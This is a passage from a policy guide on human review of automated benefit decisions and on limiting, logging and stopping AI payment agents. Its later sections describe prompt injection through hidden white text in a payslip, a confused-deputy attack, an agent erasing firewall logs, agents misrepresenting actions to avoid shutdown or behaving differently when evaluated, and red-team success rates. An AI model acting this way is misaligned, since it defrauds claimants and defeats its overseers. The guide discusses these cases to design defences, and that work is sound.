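Evidence from outside the AI system seems to matter most. A call worker could compare the score with the call and with the county's records, which still held the right information when the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for their results. A radiologist also had the original image, but it was often hard to interpret, and the radiologist had nothing else in the experiment that could settle the question. A caseworker checking an applicant's income is closer to the call worker's position if they can see the payslip.

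The call workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after a tool is introduced would do as well. Experience helped the radiologists too, but even the best group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

People also need to be good enough at the task to know when to disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues describe three tasks from one set of experiments with the same design and an equally accurate AI. In two of them:

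| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

People who were better than the AI at identifying birds could tell when to trust it, and together they were more accurate than either alone. People who could barely spot fake hotel reviews rejected some of the AI's correct answers. As AI gets better at a task, an agency's ordinary check of each answer will more often lower accuracy, as it did with the hotel reviews.

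The police and teacher experiments point to another difference, reviewers' existing beliefs. A caseworker who distrusts claimants with irregular hours might question every generous draft and approve every refusal. Her override rate would look acceptable, but she would miss the wrongful refusals that lead people to lose their homes.

Finally, the researchers measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at whether workers responded to errors at all, and found that they did. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at whether people and AI together did better than the best of either alone, and found that on average they didn't. Reviewers can catch a useful share of the AI's errors even if the combination does no better than the person or the AI would alone.

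### The EDPS checklist and its evidence

In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. It is a self-assessment tool rather than a test of legal compliance. It cites no experiments, and the research behind its main items varies in strength.

| Checklist item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Train users on known failures | Good: EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias |
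| Make users accountable through logs and audit trails | Good for accountability: it reduced automation bias in earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Logs alone are less certain |
| Give a plain-language reason for each output | Mixed: explanations can help people check an answer or persuade them to accept a wrong one |
| Show confidence scores | Weak: Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024 |
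| Cap each person's workload | Indirect: time pressure can increase over-reliance, but this doesn't tell an agency where to set the cap |
| Test users without the system | Indirect: the Allegheny workers had experience of deciding unaided |
| Insert simulated errors | Established practice in airport security; measures detection directly |
| Have two people check high-stakes decisions independently | Mostly reasoning about redundancy |
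| Let staff halt the system without reprisal | Case studies, such as the Polish jobseeker system |

The evidence on explanations is the hardest to interpret. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a machine-learning system. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. But in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

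*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a possible reason. It reanalyses all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants also learned whether their decisions were right, and worse performance when they didn't. People can learn which explanations to trust only if they are told the outcomes. This comparison is across different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

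The checklist omits two measures that seem worthwhile given this research. It has no item on judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, although the EDPS suggested this in 2025. It also doesn't explicitly require that reviewers can open the original evidence. Its closest item requires decisions to be traceable to their grounds, but an agency could meet that requirement by providing a reference number, even if reviewers have no time to look it up.

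EDPS also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, an institution should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. EDPS doesn't define "frequent", but an agency whose contract allows one wrong ruling in ten, as Nevada's does, would need to explain why its system doesn't meet that description.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The agency should first decide what appears on the reviewer's screen. For serious decisions, the caseworker can record her own view before the software shows her the draft. This gives auditors a record and, according to Mitchell and colleagues, prevents anchoring.

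The drawback is that she has to do most of the work herself, so the AI saves much less time than it was supposed to. In a quicker version, she supplies only the fact that the decision depends on. In the rent claim, the caseworker could open the payslips and type in the claimant's monthly income. If her figure differs from the system's, the software shows both and holds the refusal until she has resolved the difference. This might take a minute or two, and it would very likely expose the error if the system had mistaken monthly pay for weekly pay.

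Reviewers may dislike the extra step. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much, so complaints that the step is annoying are not evidence that it doesn't work. An agency should still check that staff aren't typing in any number to get past the screen.

### Access to the original evidence

The reviewer needs the documents themselves, not just the AI's account of them. For a rent refusal, the screen should show the payslips beside the draft, with the figures the system used marked. It should also show where each fact came from and when it was last updated.

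A summary can hide the error that the reviewer is supposed to find. The Allegheny tool showed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what might have happened if it had also shown the faulty inputs. Workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the neat list and stopped consulting the real records. An explanation is safest when it points the reviewer to a specific line in a document, as the default-judgment assistant did, because she can then check whether the line supports the claim.

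Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent's report can conceal a failure or misdescribe what the agent did, and they suggest comparing the report with the raw log of the agent's actions. An official who approves a payment should see the account number and amount that the agent will send to the bank, rather than a statement that everything matches.

Privacy rules can keep reviewers from seeing information they need. EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need. That is sensible for a union subscription on a payslip, but if the agency also hides sick pay, the caseworker may not understand why one month's income was unusual. Before deciding to hide a field, the agency should test on old cases whether reviewers can do without it.

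### Time and workload

An agency can find a realistic review time by asking experienced staff to decide a sample of cases without AI and timing them. The review should take at least as long as reading the file. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word file takes eight minutes to read, and a caseworker with 40 seconds can read fewer than 170 words of it.

The time per case then determines the maximum workload. If reviewing a refusal takes ten minutes and a caseworker has six hours for review, she can handle 36 in a shift. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. When the queue exceeds the quota, the agency has to add staff, delay cases or give the AI less to do. It shouldn't quietly raise the quota, because each reviewer would catch fewer errors while the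 published procedure stayed the same.

Reducing the number of approval requests also protects reviewers' attention. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest using software to check anything that doesn't need judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can assess them together. An official might approve one complete change to a claimant's record instead of approving twelve steps separately. The grouped actions must have a common purpose, because bundling 50 unrelated refusals would only make it faster to approve them unread.

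Performance targets can make all of these measures ineffective. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where they differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and that many processed notices without proper review. An agency that sets a workload cap should also remove any bonus or ranking that rewards people for exceeding it.

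### Authority to refuse

A reviewer's job description should state that she can reject the AI's output, and the EDPS includes this in its checklist. She also needs to know whether, after rejecting a draft refusal, she can grant the claim herself or it goes back to the same system for another draft.

Disagreeing with an AI system often takes more effort than agreeing. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, and a reviewer elsewhere might have to write a justification. Some extra effort is reasonable, since people also overrule correct outputs. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, a tired reviewer has a strong reason to agree. The agency can make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason either way. For a refusal, the caseworker could identify the document that proves the claimant's income is too high. Quality staff should then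 examine agreements as well as overrides.

Permission isn't enough if managers want a particular result. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. According to EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. In a benefits office under pressure to cut spending, caseworkers might accept doubtful refusals without anyone telling them to.

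Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who reviews an output not benefit from approving it. A manager whose budget depends on making fewer rent payments shouldn't supervise the people who check refusals. For systemic problems, EDPS also recommends that operators be able to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. A caseworker who finds the same payslip error three times in a morning should be able to halt all similar refusals, not just correct the ones on her desk.

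### A second reviewer for grave decisions

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Independence matters because a second reviewer who sees the AI's draft and the first caseworker's signature before opening the file already has two reasons to agree.

The EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, and parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. Sequential review leaves time for reflection and makes it clear who checked whom. Parallel review is better at preventing one person's opinion from influencing the other's. If the agency also hides the AI's answer from one of the two reviewers, that person's judgement can't be anchored to it.

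If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and miss the rest independently, together they miss 16%, compared with 40% for one reviewer. Real reviewers won't be that independent, because they have had the same training and some files are misleading to everyone. In the worst case, both miss exactly the same errors and the second review catches nothing new.

A second ten-minute review of all 2,000 monthly refusals in the rent example would take another 333 hours a month. The agency could reserve second reviews for cases such as families already facing eviction. It also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. The EDPS calls for a documented tie-breaking process that involves senior managers where necessary. The agency should hold the refusal until that process is finished.

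### Planted errors and feedback

An agency can plant errors to measure what share of them reviewers catch, then use that detection rate in its calculations instead of an assumed one. The EDPS recommends recording both accuracy and speed, and running these exercises only when they won't harm operators' performance or affect real people.

The agency needs to plant enough errors to estimate how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 74%. If one caseworker catches 6 of 10, her true rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%. The agency can draw a conclusion about the team within a month or so, but it should collect results for much longer before judging an individual.

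An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers should also plant correct drafts and count how many they reject. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error but also delay every valid payment. Staff who know about the test may become suspicious of all drafts for a while, and counting only the errors they catch would reward them for it.

Airport screeners who use Threat Image Projection find out immediately whether they spotted the fictional weapon. Caseworkers should get feedback just as quickly, and also hear what later audits and appeals found in their cases. Otherwise, a caseworker may never learn that a refusal she approved was wrong, and she cannot work out which kinds of draft to trust less.

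Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors should be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for performance ratings. If that happens, reviewers will concentrate on recognising when they are being tested. Reporting results for the whole team by default and changing the planted errors often both make this less likely.

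### Practice without the AI

People who only check drafts gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens.

The EDPS recommends periodically testing people's decisions without the system and rotating staff between tasks. A benefits agency could have each caseworker decide claims from the original documents for one day a month. This keeps her skills up and shows how accurate and fast she is without AI, which the agency needs to know to judge whether the AI helps. New staff should spend longer on unaided work before they review anything because, unlike the Allegheny workers, they have no earlier experience to rely on.

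Reviewers' practice has to include difficult claims. If the system handles claims from people with three part-time jobs badly, a day of practice on simple claims with one salary won't prepare reviewers to notice the errors.

### Signs that review is failing

When human review is failing, there are usually signs of it in ordinary records. Some of the signs below come from Mitchell and colleagues, and others follow from the experiments above.

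| What has gone wrong | Sign in the records | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the file | Approvals take less time than reading it would | Lower the workload cap |
| Reviewers are tired | Review times and overrides fall during a shift, though the cases are similar | Shorten sessions and add breaks |
| The AI's answer anchors them | They often change a recorded first judgement to match the draft, including when it is wrong | Ask for the deciding fact first and give feedback |
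| They can't reach the evidence | They never open the source documents, or audits find errors that only those documents reveal | Put the documents beside the draft |
| They don't feel free to disagree | One office has almost no overrides while similar offices have many | Interview staff without their manager |
| They accept what fits their beliefs | They catch fewer planted errors for some groups, or fewer wrongful refusals than wrongful grants | Have someone decide a sample without seeing names or the AI's answer |
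| They have lost the skill | Their accuracy without AI falls from one year to the next | Increase unaided practice |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, review times might fall because the agency improved the screen. Planted errors help to check this. If reviewers still catch as many as before, the faster approvals are an improvement.

Review time, like the override rate, should rise with the difficulty of the case. A caseworker who spends two minutes on a single payslip and the same on a file with three employers is probably not checking the second one properly. Another warning sign is that she stops asking for more documents in high-stakes cases.

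Agencies should be wary when a vendor offers reviewers' approval rates as proof of quality. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confidently worded outputs that are easy to skim, developers treat those approvals as success, and training then produces more such outputs. The system would be approved more often without becoming more accurate. Agencies can avoid this by judging the system on independently audited cases.

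### A wrongful refusal that passes both checks

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error if the facts were wrong before they reached her. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules instead of learning from past cases, and legal experts check how it encodes the law. The municipality stresses in its public register that Avola only supports caseworkers, who make the final decision.

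A member of the municipal ombudsman's staff pointed out that the data could be out of date. The researchers used this to build a hypothetical case, which might go as follows:

1. A claimant loses her job, but the official record still shows her old wage, because she hasn't updated it or a server has failed.
2. Avola reads the old wage and applies the law to it correctly. It finds that she earns too much.
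3. The caseworker trusts the result because she thinks of Avola as simply implementing the law. If she checks the official record, it agrees.
4. She approves the refusal, and the claimant loses benefits to which she is entitled.

In Avola, the error is a wrong wage in the record, so the caseworker has no faulty reasoning to find. Judging the case first wouldn't help if she used the same record, and a second reviewer would read the same wage. More time would help only if she used it to look outside that record.

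She needs a source that doesn't depend on the record. The screen could show that the wage is seven months old, and the agency could bar any refusal that relies on income data older than, say, two months until someone has confirmed the data with the claimant. A phone call or a recent payslip would then reveal the lost job. Planted errors should include stale records too, or the agency will measure only how well its staff catch mistakes in Avola's output.

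Nobody knows how often this happens. The study had eight participants from the municipality, the ombudsman and civil society groups, and none was a caseworker. One participant noted that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or having to justify to quality staff any departure from Avola. Any complaint from the claimant may go back to the caseworker responsible for her case. In its rights assessment, the municipality wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, and de Troya and colleagues found that it did not track error metrics.

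*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that suits the register's assurance about caseworkers. The title, a word coined or adopted by analogy with "greenwashing", refers to language that uses a human in the loop to make a system look safe without disclosing its weaknesses. The paper advises asking whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect she has on those decisions, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. The municipality could easily answer the first question. To answer the other two, it would have to give caseworkers some files with outdated wages and count how many they refused.

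## Limiting and watching AI that acts without approval

If nobody approves each action an agent takes, the agency must decide in advance what the agent can do and have a way to stop it and repair any damage. The Government of Canada groups these controls under two principles. Under bounded autonomy, an agent works within explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope, which makes harmful actions less likely. Recoverability, described earlier, reduces the harm from actions the limits didn't prevent.

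Suppose the rent agency has underpaid some claimants because its system misread their payslips, and it sets up an AI agent to correct this. The agent compares each claimant's payslips with what the agency paid, works out the shortfall and pays it. Automating this carries risks because the agent can spend public money and reads documents that strangers upload, even though the sums are small and the agency owes these people the money.

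### What the official guidance asks for

Canada's guide and Australia's June 2026 addendum both cover agents in government. The addendum separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. The security guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write.

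| | Government of Canada | Digital Transformation Agency (Australia) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suitable tasks** | Mostly narrow internal work | No general limit | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
| **Approval** | Before any action that changes a record or spends money, unless it has little impact and is trivial to reverse | Must make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions; should keep approvals for high-impact tools | Before any high-impact action |
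| **Logs** | In a system the agent can't change | Should log activity across agents and tools | Agents have no write access |
| **Stop** | A switch outside the agent | Must set minimum technical requirements for a "kill switch" | Live monitoring and interruption |

Under the security guidance, the payment agent might not qualify at all, because payslips are sensitive. Under Canada's guide, a person would normally confirm each payment, since getting money back from a claimant is rarely trivial. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires either a human-in-the-loop or a human-on-the-loop model, so the agent could pay while a supervisor watches, but a monthly audit alone would not be enough.

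None of the three documents measures how much harm its controls prevent, so an agency has to judge each control by which failures it can contain.

### A narrow task

An agent with a vague goal can reach it in ways nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. If the rent agency told its agent to reduce the number of open underpayment cases, the agent could close them without paying anyone. A safer task is to compare payslips with payments for a given list of claims over the past twelve months, and to pay any shortfall. The agency can also explicitly prohibit certain actions, such as reducing a payment.

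Giving an agent a narrow task helps keep it from doing other work and makes it easier to test. But the task description is only an instruction, which the agent can misread or ignore. A narrow task also doesn't prevent errors within it, so an agent that misreads a payslip will still pay the wrong amount.

### Read-only access by default

Limits on access still hold when the agent misunderstands its instructions. The Government of Canada recommends limiting agents to viewing and drafting where possible, and letting them act only for the step that needs it. The payment agent needs to read the payslips and payment histories of the claimants on its list, but not to edit them or see anyone else's.

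Read-only access prevents accidental changes to records, but an agent that can read personal data and send emails could still leak that data. In a Canadian case study, an agent that scans documents therefore has read-only access, and external sharing is off by default.

### Permissions for single actions

The payment agent needs some access to the payment system, but general access would also let it add payees or change bank details. The agency should allow it only to pay claims on the list, each to the account already on file for that claim.

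Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and checks the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, because the agent uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. The guidance recommends checking authorisation at every request and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

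Single-action permissions reduce what an attacker can gain, but they don't check whether a payment is correct. If the agent pays $180 instead of $80, the payment still goes through because the agent is permitted to make payments.

The agent also needs its own identity, as the Digital Transformation Agency requires. Staff can then distinguish the payments it makes from a caseworker's and cut off its access without locking anyone else out.

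### Limits on number and value

Canada's guide recommends rate limits, which cap how often an agent can act. A payment agent should have limits on money too. Suppose the agency allows $200 per payment, $300 per claimant each month and 40 payments a day. The most that the agent can wrongly pay out is:

maximum loss = largest payment × payments per day × days until someone stops it

At $200 a payment and 40 payments a day, the agency could lose $16,000 if staff take two days to notice a fault. Noticing in one day would halve this loss, and so would lowering the payment limit to $100. Without the monthly limit per claimant, the agent could send one person $8,000 a day in 40 separate payments.

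These limits reduce the damage from mass errors, such as a loop that pays the same shortfall repeatedly. They don't catch errors below the limit, and they delay correct payments. For example, if a fault underpaid 2,000 people, the agent would need 50 working days to pay them all what they were owed.

### Approval for irreversible steps

Some actions need a person's approval even when the agent does everything else alone. For the payment agent, these could include payments over $200, payments to an account that changed recently and any attempt to recover money from a claimant. An agent that misjudges a payment could also misjudge whether it needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

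For ordinary payments, the agency can make corrections easier to reverse by having the payment system hold each one for 24 hours, so staff can cancel it before any money leaves. This brings the agent closer to meeting Canada's exception for low-impact, trivially reversible actions.

Approvals should be few, to limit approval fatigue. The strongest evidence of this fatigue comes from programming, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve each action by default. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

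The automated check blocked 937 commands, and people rejected only six that it had allowed. Adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A wrong payment also looks much more ordinary than a dangerous command, so the automated check might do worse in a benefits office. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Even so, an agency shouldn't assume that an approval button on every payment would protect it.

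The choice of what a person must approve may also matter. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans it proposed, probably because plans give people more to disagree with. An official could approve the list of claims and the calculation method before each run, and leave individual payments to the other controls.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. To prevent this, the software around the agent should write the log, and the agent should have no way to edit it.

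The Government of Canada recommends logging each tool the agent uses, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent passed to it. It recommends logging the actual values only where oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. The payment agent is such a case, because a log without amounts and account numbers wouldn't show whom the agent overpaid.

The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests recording the model's written reasoning. This can help, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to an action. Investigators should therefore check it against the log, as they would an agent's report.

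A protected log preserves evidence but doesn't prevent any payment. It can also be falsely reassuring. In the procurement example, the entries look legitimate because a trusted agent did approve the payments.

### Alerts

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier of people overseeing a coding agent, participants often missed silent defects but readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed. Alerts can therefore help by making silent problems visible.

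One alert could go off when the total the agent reports differs from the total the bank pays out. Another could go off whenever the payment system refuses an action, since an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions is either malfunctioning or under attack. Australian agencies must monitor agents continuously, and the Digital Transformation Agency suggests watching for drift from the agent's goals, attacks through its inputs and changes in its authority.

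Alerts help staff discover faults sooner, but only if someone is on duty to respond. At night and at weekends, an alert should pause the agent automatically. Alerts also detect only the patterns that someone thought to look for, so they can miss an $80 overpayment to an ordinary claimant because nothing about it looks unusual.

### An external stop

A stop mechanism has to work without the agent's cooperation. An agent stuck in a loop may never process an instruction to stop, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. The simplest external way to stop the payment agent is for an employee to revoke its credentials in the payment system.

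Pressing the stop button prevents further payments but can't recall money already sent. It may also miss payments still in the queue, so the same button should cancel those. While payments are stopped, claimants who need their money must wait, and the agency needs staff who can make urgent corrections by hand.

The agency should practise stopping the agent. During a drill, it could collect evidence that Canada's guide suggests, including the time taken to pause the agent, the time taken to fix the problem and the number of cases affected.

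### A tested way to restore the earlier state

IT staff often repair a system by rolling it back to a saved copy. The Digital Transformation Agency requires fail-safes and gives automatic rollback as an example. Rollback works well when a version of the agent's software is faulty, but it can make payment errors worse.

Suppose the agent makes 40 wrong payments on Tuesday, and staff restore Monday night's payment records. The records no longer show those payments, although the claimants have the money. When the agent restarts, it finds the same shortfalls and pays the claimants again. Staff should instead keep the record of each payment, mark it as mistaken and add a correcting entry.

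*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists this as a separate kind of failure, in which restoring a system doesn't undo the consequences outside it, and suggests measuring the effects that remain and their cost. A rehearsal on dummy claims would show whether the agency can correct its own records, but a claimant who has spent the money may still be unable to repay it.

### A document with hidden instructions

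A fraudster gets into a claimant's online account and uploads a payslip. The fraudster has added white text on the white background, telling the agent that the claimant's bank details have changed and that it should pay $200 to a new account. A person wouldn't see the text, but the agent reads it. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system processes.

The Government of Canada advises agencies to design agents that treat documents as data and never as instructions. The system in its case study also converts documents to plain text, which removes links and scripts. But a hidden instruction can survive this conversion because it is already text.

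If the agent obeys the sentence, giving it a narrow task hasn't helped, because it has stopped following its original instructions. But it has no permission to change bank details and can only pay the account on file, so the payment system rejects the request. The log records the attempt, and an alert pauses the agent. No money leaves, and staff can use the log to find the document that contained the sentence.

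A more modest attack would be more likely to succeed. Suppose a claimant hides a sentence in his payslip understating his earnings. The agent calculates a shortfall of $200 and pays it to the account on file. The type of payment and the amount are both permitted, so the system neither refuses the payment nor raises an alert. The limits cap his gain at $300 a month, and if hundreds of people copied him, the sudden rise in $200 payments could trigger an alert. Otherwise, the agency would probably find the fraud only by comparing his earnings with tax records or having a person read his payslip in an audit.

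Resistance to these attacks varies between products. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a similar check on and 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since updated its check, and the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. Even a low rate can be dangerous because an attacker can try again. At 5.83%, a fraudster who made twelve independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

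### What people notice when they check an agent's work

A supervisor who doesn't approve each payment still has to look at some of them, and the agency has to decide what she sees. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of an AI agent that browsed the web to carry out tasks and answer questions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

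In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, using a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

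The researchers then built a new display that showed the ordinary list of steps along with requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The first two rows below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
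| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, although with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. They didn't find more errors, and they were more confident when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks marking requirements as completed may have contributed to this confidence, since some ticks were wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks like these.

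The payment agent's supervisor should still see its assumptions, such as "February payslip missing; used January's earnings". She could then question that guess. But the agency shouldn't assume that a better display will help her catch more errors. It should test the display with planted mistakes, as it would for caseworkers.

### How approval habits change with experience

People who use agents regularly tend to stop approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

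In February, Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users were monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. By August, it argued that a 97% approval rate suggested many users were approving requests by reflex. Both could be true, since a person might approve routine requests without thinking and still notice when the agent goes wrong. But the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and some interrupted only because the agent was slow.

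Programmers' habits with AI agents are a poor model for a benefits office, because programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code but the office can't easily recover a payment. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic examined across its customers were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

If staff can change an agent's permission settings themselves, some are likely to loosen them. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An agency should therefore set an agent's permissions centrally and change them based on evidence, so that they don't loosen gradually as staff get tired of permission requests.

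### Widening autonomy in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and independence step by step, and reducing them after failures. The Digital Transformation Agency forbids agencies to go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security suit the level of autonomy. Neither sets numerical thresholds. For the payment agent, they might look like this:

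| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Calculates corrections but pays nothing; staff do the same cases without seeing its answers | At most 5 wrong amounts in 500 cases, and no wrong claimant | Not applicable |
| Approval | Prepares each payment for a person to approve | The same result in 500 more cases, and no unexpected effects in other systems | More than 1% wrong amounts |
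| Small payments | Pays up to $50 after a 24-hour hold | The same result in 500 audited payments, and successful stop and restore drills | Any payment to the wrong person, or more than 1% wrong amounts |
| Full limits | Pays up to $200 after a 24-hour hold | Not applicable | The same |

In parallel running, the agent and the staff work on the same cases, but only the staff's decisions take effect. The agency can compare their decisions without putting claimants at risk. When the decisions differ, an experienced colleague should judge which was right, because staff make mistakes too. The number of cases limits what the agency can conclude. Even 500 cases without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%.

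Some problems won't appear until the agent acts. Canada's drafting agent closed tickets because of a rule in the ticketing system, and a parallel run with no connection to that system wouldn't have revealed this. A real rent payment might trigger an automatic letter or change another benefit. Fraudsters have little reason to attack an agent that can't pay them, so the agency should test it with its own documents containing hidden instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that AI systems may behave differently during an evaluation, which is a reason to keep auditing after every stage.

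The agency should set the thresholds before it sees any results. After a year of work on the agent, managers will find it easy to justify accepting 2% instead of 1%. Only the accountable owner should be able to move the agent forward, but anyone on duty should be able to move it back at once. The agency also has to keep enough trained staff to take over the work. Otherwise, moving the agent back would create a queue of unpaid claimants, and managers would hesitate to do it.

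Many organisations still let their agents take only a few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes.

### Testing again after a change

Evidence from one version of an agent may not apply to the next. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the relevant law changes. An agency should also reassess them when the model or its settings change, since a shorter reasoning setting more than doubled one model's error rate in the tests described earlier. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should require notice of updates and, where possible, let the agency keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

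The payment agent's test set could include ordinary claims, claims that failed in the past, claims with missing payslips, and documents with hidden instructions. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to check whether an agent passes accurate information to its tools. For the payment agent, this means comparing the amount and account number in each payment request with the correct ones. If the model changes, the agent should return to parallel running. A smaller change, such as a new payslip format, might require only rerunning the test set and a few days of human approval.

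Vendors can also change how much approval a product requires. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching new Claude Code sessions on several plans from approval of each action to its automated check. Customers who had set their own default kept it, and enterprise customers could at first choose whether to switch. An agency on an affected plan that had never set a default could have moved from a human-in-the-loop model to a human-on-the-loop one without deciding to.

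An agency that no longer needs an agent has to do more than switch it off. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to shut down the agent's processes and remove or repurpose its data, memory and tools. Canada's guide adds removing its access and archiving the records. If the payment agent's credentials still work a year later, anyone who finds them can make payments in its name while nobody is monitoring it.

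## Deciding who answers for the outcome

If the payment agent sends a claimant $180 when the agency owes her $80, someone has to explain the payment to her, someone is legally liable for it, and someone had the power to prevent it. Officials use the word "accountable" for all of these, but they are often different people. For a wrongful refusal of rent support, they might be:

| | A caseworker approves each refusal | The system refuses by itself |
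|---|---|---|
| **Who must explain it** | The caseworker, who knows what she checked but perhaps not how the system read the payslip | The accountable owner, working from logs |
| **Who is legally liable** | Normally the agency | Normally the agency, if the law treats the output as a decision at all |
| **Who could have prevented it** | The caseworker, if she had the payslip and enough time; otherwise whoever designed her screen and set her workload | The people who tested the system, set its limits and let it run |
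| **Where blame tends to settle** | On the caseworker | On nobody |

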